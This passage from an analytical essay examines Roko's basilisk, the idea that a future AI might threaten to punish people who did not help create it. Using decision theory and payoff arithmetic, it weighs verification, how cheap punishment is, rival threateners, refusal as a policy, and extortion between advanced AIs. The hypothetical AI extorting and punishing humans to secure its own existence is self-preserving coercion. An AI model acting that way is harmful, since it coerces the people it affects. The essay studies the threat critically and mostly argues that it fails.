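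Cooperation and extortion also differ in the motive to verify. Two players who want to cooperate both gain if each can verify the other, so both will work at it, whereas the target of a threat gains nothing by becoming able to verify it. The threat is unprofitable because she can't verify it, and if she worked to change that, she would give the AI its reason to punish. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* concludes that further thought about such threats is either pointless or harmful to the thinker.

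The argument from ignorance is weakest when punishment is very cheap. If punishing costs the AI *c* and help is worth *G*, it gains by punishing when

s − t > c/G

In the table c/G is 1/11, but it could be far smaller for a superintelligence, which might need almost no effort to punish one person. One defender of the threat suggested that it could also punish only in a small random fraction of cases. If c/G were one in a million, a difference of one in a million between s and t would be enough to make punishing worthwhile. In an earlier round of the argument, someone asked whether an AI could be sure that the relevant chance was below one in 10^24. The reply was that it could, because it would know that the person had no way of knowing. That is right if the person's beliefs don't respond at all to the AI's real policy, because s − t is then exactly zero and the size of c doesn't matter. Nobody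 has proved that the response is exactly zero, but those who fear the threat have to show that it isn't, and in which direction it goes, and they haven't done so.

### Too many possible threateners

Another objection is that the person doesn't know whose threat to obey. If one possible AI would punish her for not helping it, a rival might punish her for helping. Contributors also imagined a second AI that made the same threat as the first but added a large reward for its supporters, so a self-interested person would support it instead. A third AI could presumably offer even more.

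Defenders of the threat answered that these possibilities aren't equally likely. People sometimes compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. The usual answer to Pascal is that a god who punishes belief is as conceivable as one who punishes disbelief. But the defenders said that nearly any AI with a goal would prefer to exist, and that an AI that wanted people not to create it would be much stranger. One of them appealed in this exchange to the chess engine that would sooner lose a pawn than a queen.

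They are right that these minds are not all equally likely. One opponent estimated that 10^100 or more minds might be making such threats and concluded that none of them was worth considering. That follows only if the probability is spread fairly evenly among them, and an AI that people on Earth might soon build deserves more probability than an arbitrary mind on the list.

The person can't tell what to do from the preference for existing, however, because each AI wants to exist itself, and helping one usually makes its rivals less likely to exist. The defenders suggested that similar AIs might regard one another as the same being, or that all AIs indifferent to human welfare might act as a bloc. But an AI content to see a near-copy built in its place has little to gain by threatening someone whose help would only decide which of the two is built. And AIs able to form a bloc might equally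 agree to ban extortion, which wastes resources they could all use.

She also doesn't need the threats to cancel exactly. Let *q* be the probability that she will suffer punishment if she doesn't help a particular AI, and *r* the probability that a rival will punish her if she does. With the payoffs in the table, refusing costs her 10q on average and helping costs her 1 + 10r, so she should help only if

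q − r > 0.1

If q were 3 percent and r were 1 percent, the first AI would be three times as likely as its rival to punish her, but she should still refuse.

The required difference between q and r shrinks as the punishment gets worse. If she stood to lose a million instead of 10, the required difference would be one in a million, and she could hardly claim to know that q and r were that close. So she can't rely on the number of possible threateners to dismiss a threat whose imagined penalty can grow without limit. She needs a reason to think that q itself is negligible, and the argument about bluffing is more likely to provide one.

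### Refusing as a policy

According to *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, the most common response to the basilisk is to say that one would never give in to such a threat. In the paper's FDT version of this response, an agent who reliably ignores blackmail does better than one who sometimes gives in, because nobody has a reason to blackmail her. Yudkowsky has said that, under theories like his, rational agents should "ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)".

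Suppose the person is considering whether to be someone who helps any AI whose threat she finds convincing. To do this well, she has to know which AI is likely to exist, what it would count as help, and whether her efforts would make any difference to its creation. She also has to know that it would punish her if she refused and spare her if she complied. If she is wrong about any of these, she could end up helping the wrong AI or giving in to a bluff.

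Refusing every such threat requires none of that. She does the same thing whichever AI is coming and whatever it wants. The policy works against any threatener that would lose something by punishing and punishes only to get something in return. She can know these facts about incentives without knowing how the AI thinks, just as the bank manager could have predicted from incentives what thieves would do once the guards had gone. The AI does have to know something about her, or at least about people in general, but it can learn this far more easily than she can learn about the AI. If it comes to exist on Earth, it can read what people wrote and see what they did.

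The policy carries the risk that an AI punishes her anyway, in which case she loses 10 instead of the 1 she would have lost by giving in. With the table's payoffs, refusing is still better as long as the chance of this is below 10 percent, and being known to refuse helps lower that chance.

### Where refusal could fail

Her policy of refusing protects her only if the AI decides separately whether to punish each person. In another thread, one participant proposed committing in advance never to give in, and another replied that "two can play that game", since a blackmailer could commit to threatening everyone, whatever it predicted about each person's response. A third thought the two commitments were different, because committing to blackmail people who won't give in loses money. That is true if everyone refuses. But in the table, an AI that punishes every refuser earns 11s − 1, which is positive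 if more than one person in eleven gives in because of the punishment policy. If enough other people would yield to a punishment they could verify, the AI might still punish her for refusing.

She may also be unable to commit herself to refusing. One contributor thought that a person could escape the threat by resolving to refuse before working out what the AI would do, but doubted that a human could keep that resolution. The agent who simulated Newcomb's predictor had the same trouble once she knew the forecast. The contributor added, however, that human weakness can protect people in place of a commitment. The threat doesn't work on those who can't follow the argument to its end or find it too strange to act on, a group that includes most people.

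*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* raises the possibility that an AI might suspect it is in a simulation whose makers will punish it if it doesn't carry out the threat. It would then have an ordinary causal reason to punish, just as the CDT agent who might be a simulation had a causal reason to take one box. If the AI gives this a probability *m* and expects to lose *K* for showing mercy, punishing is the better option when m × K is more than 1, and nothing the person does will change that. But the argument needs a reason why the makers of the simulation would want the threat carried out. They could just as well be testing the AI for restraint, and if the AI has no reason to expect one test more than the other, it has no reason to punish.

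A blanket refusal can also go too far, because it isn't always clear what counts as a threat. One participant in the debate admitted that he couldn't formally distinguish blackmail from other bargaining. Laws carry the threat of penalties, and most people sensibly obey them, since courts have a long public record of imposing those penalties and need the public to keep believing that they will. In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects every offer below half gives up a lot of money when the two players honestly disagree about what is fair.

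Some decision theorists recommend a softer rule for such cases, under which a player accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Suppose the proposer demands $6 of the $10. If the responder accepts with a probability of 80 percent, the proposer averages $4.80, less than the $5 he would get from an even split. The responder averages $3.20, while a strict refuser would get nothing. The same rule hardly differs from refusal when applied to the AI in the table. The AI gets 0 if it leaves her alone, so threatening her becomes profitable if she gives in with a probability above 1 in 11.

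Most of these arguments protect people because people are much less able than the AI to model another mind. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work but was "pretty worried" about the time after AI arrives, when that argument would no longer apply. Two advanced AIs might be able to check whether a threat was real. Andrew Critch, whom the post quotes at length, expects that such minds would do this mainly with short proofs about each other, because nested simulations take too much computation. He also expects there to be many such minds, which would settle on common norms as societies do. The worried contributor from the later thread doubted that those norms would cover humans, who can't take part in the reasoning that produces them. Between the AIs themselves, protection would have to come from a norm against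 extortion instead of from ignorance, and nobody yet knows whether they would adopt one.
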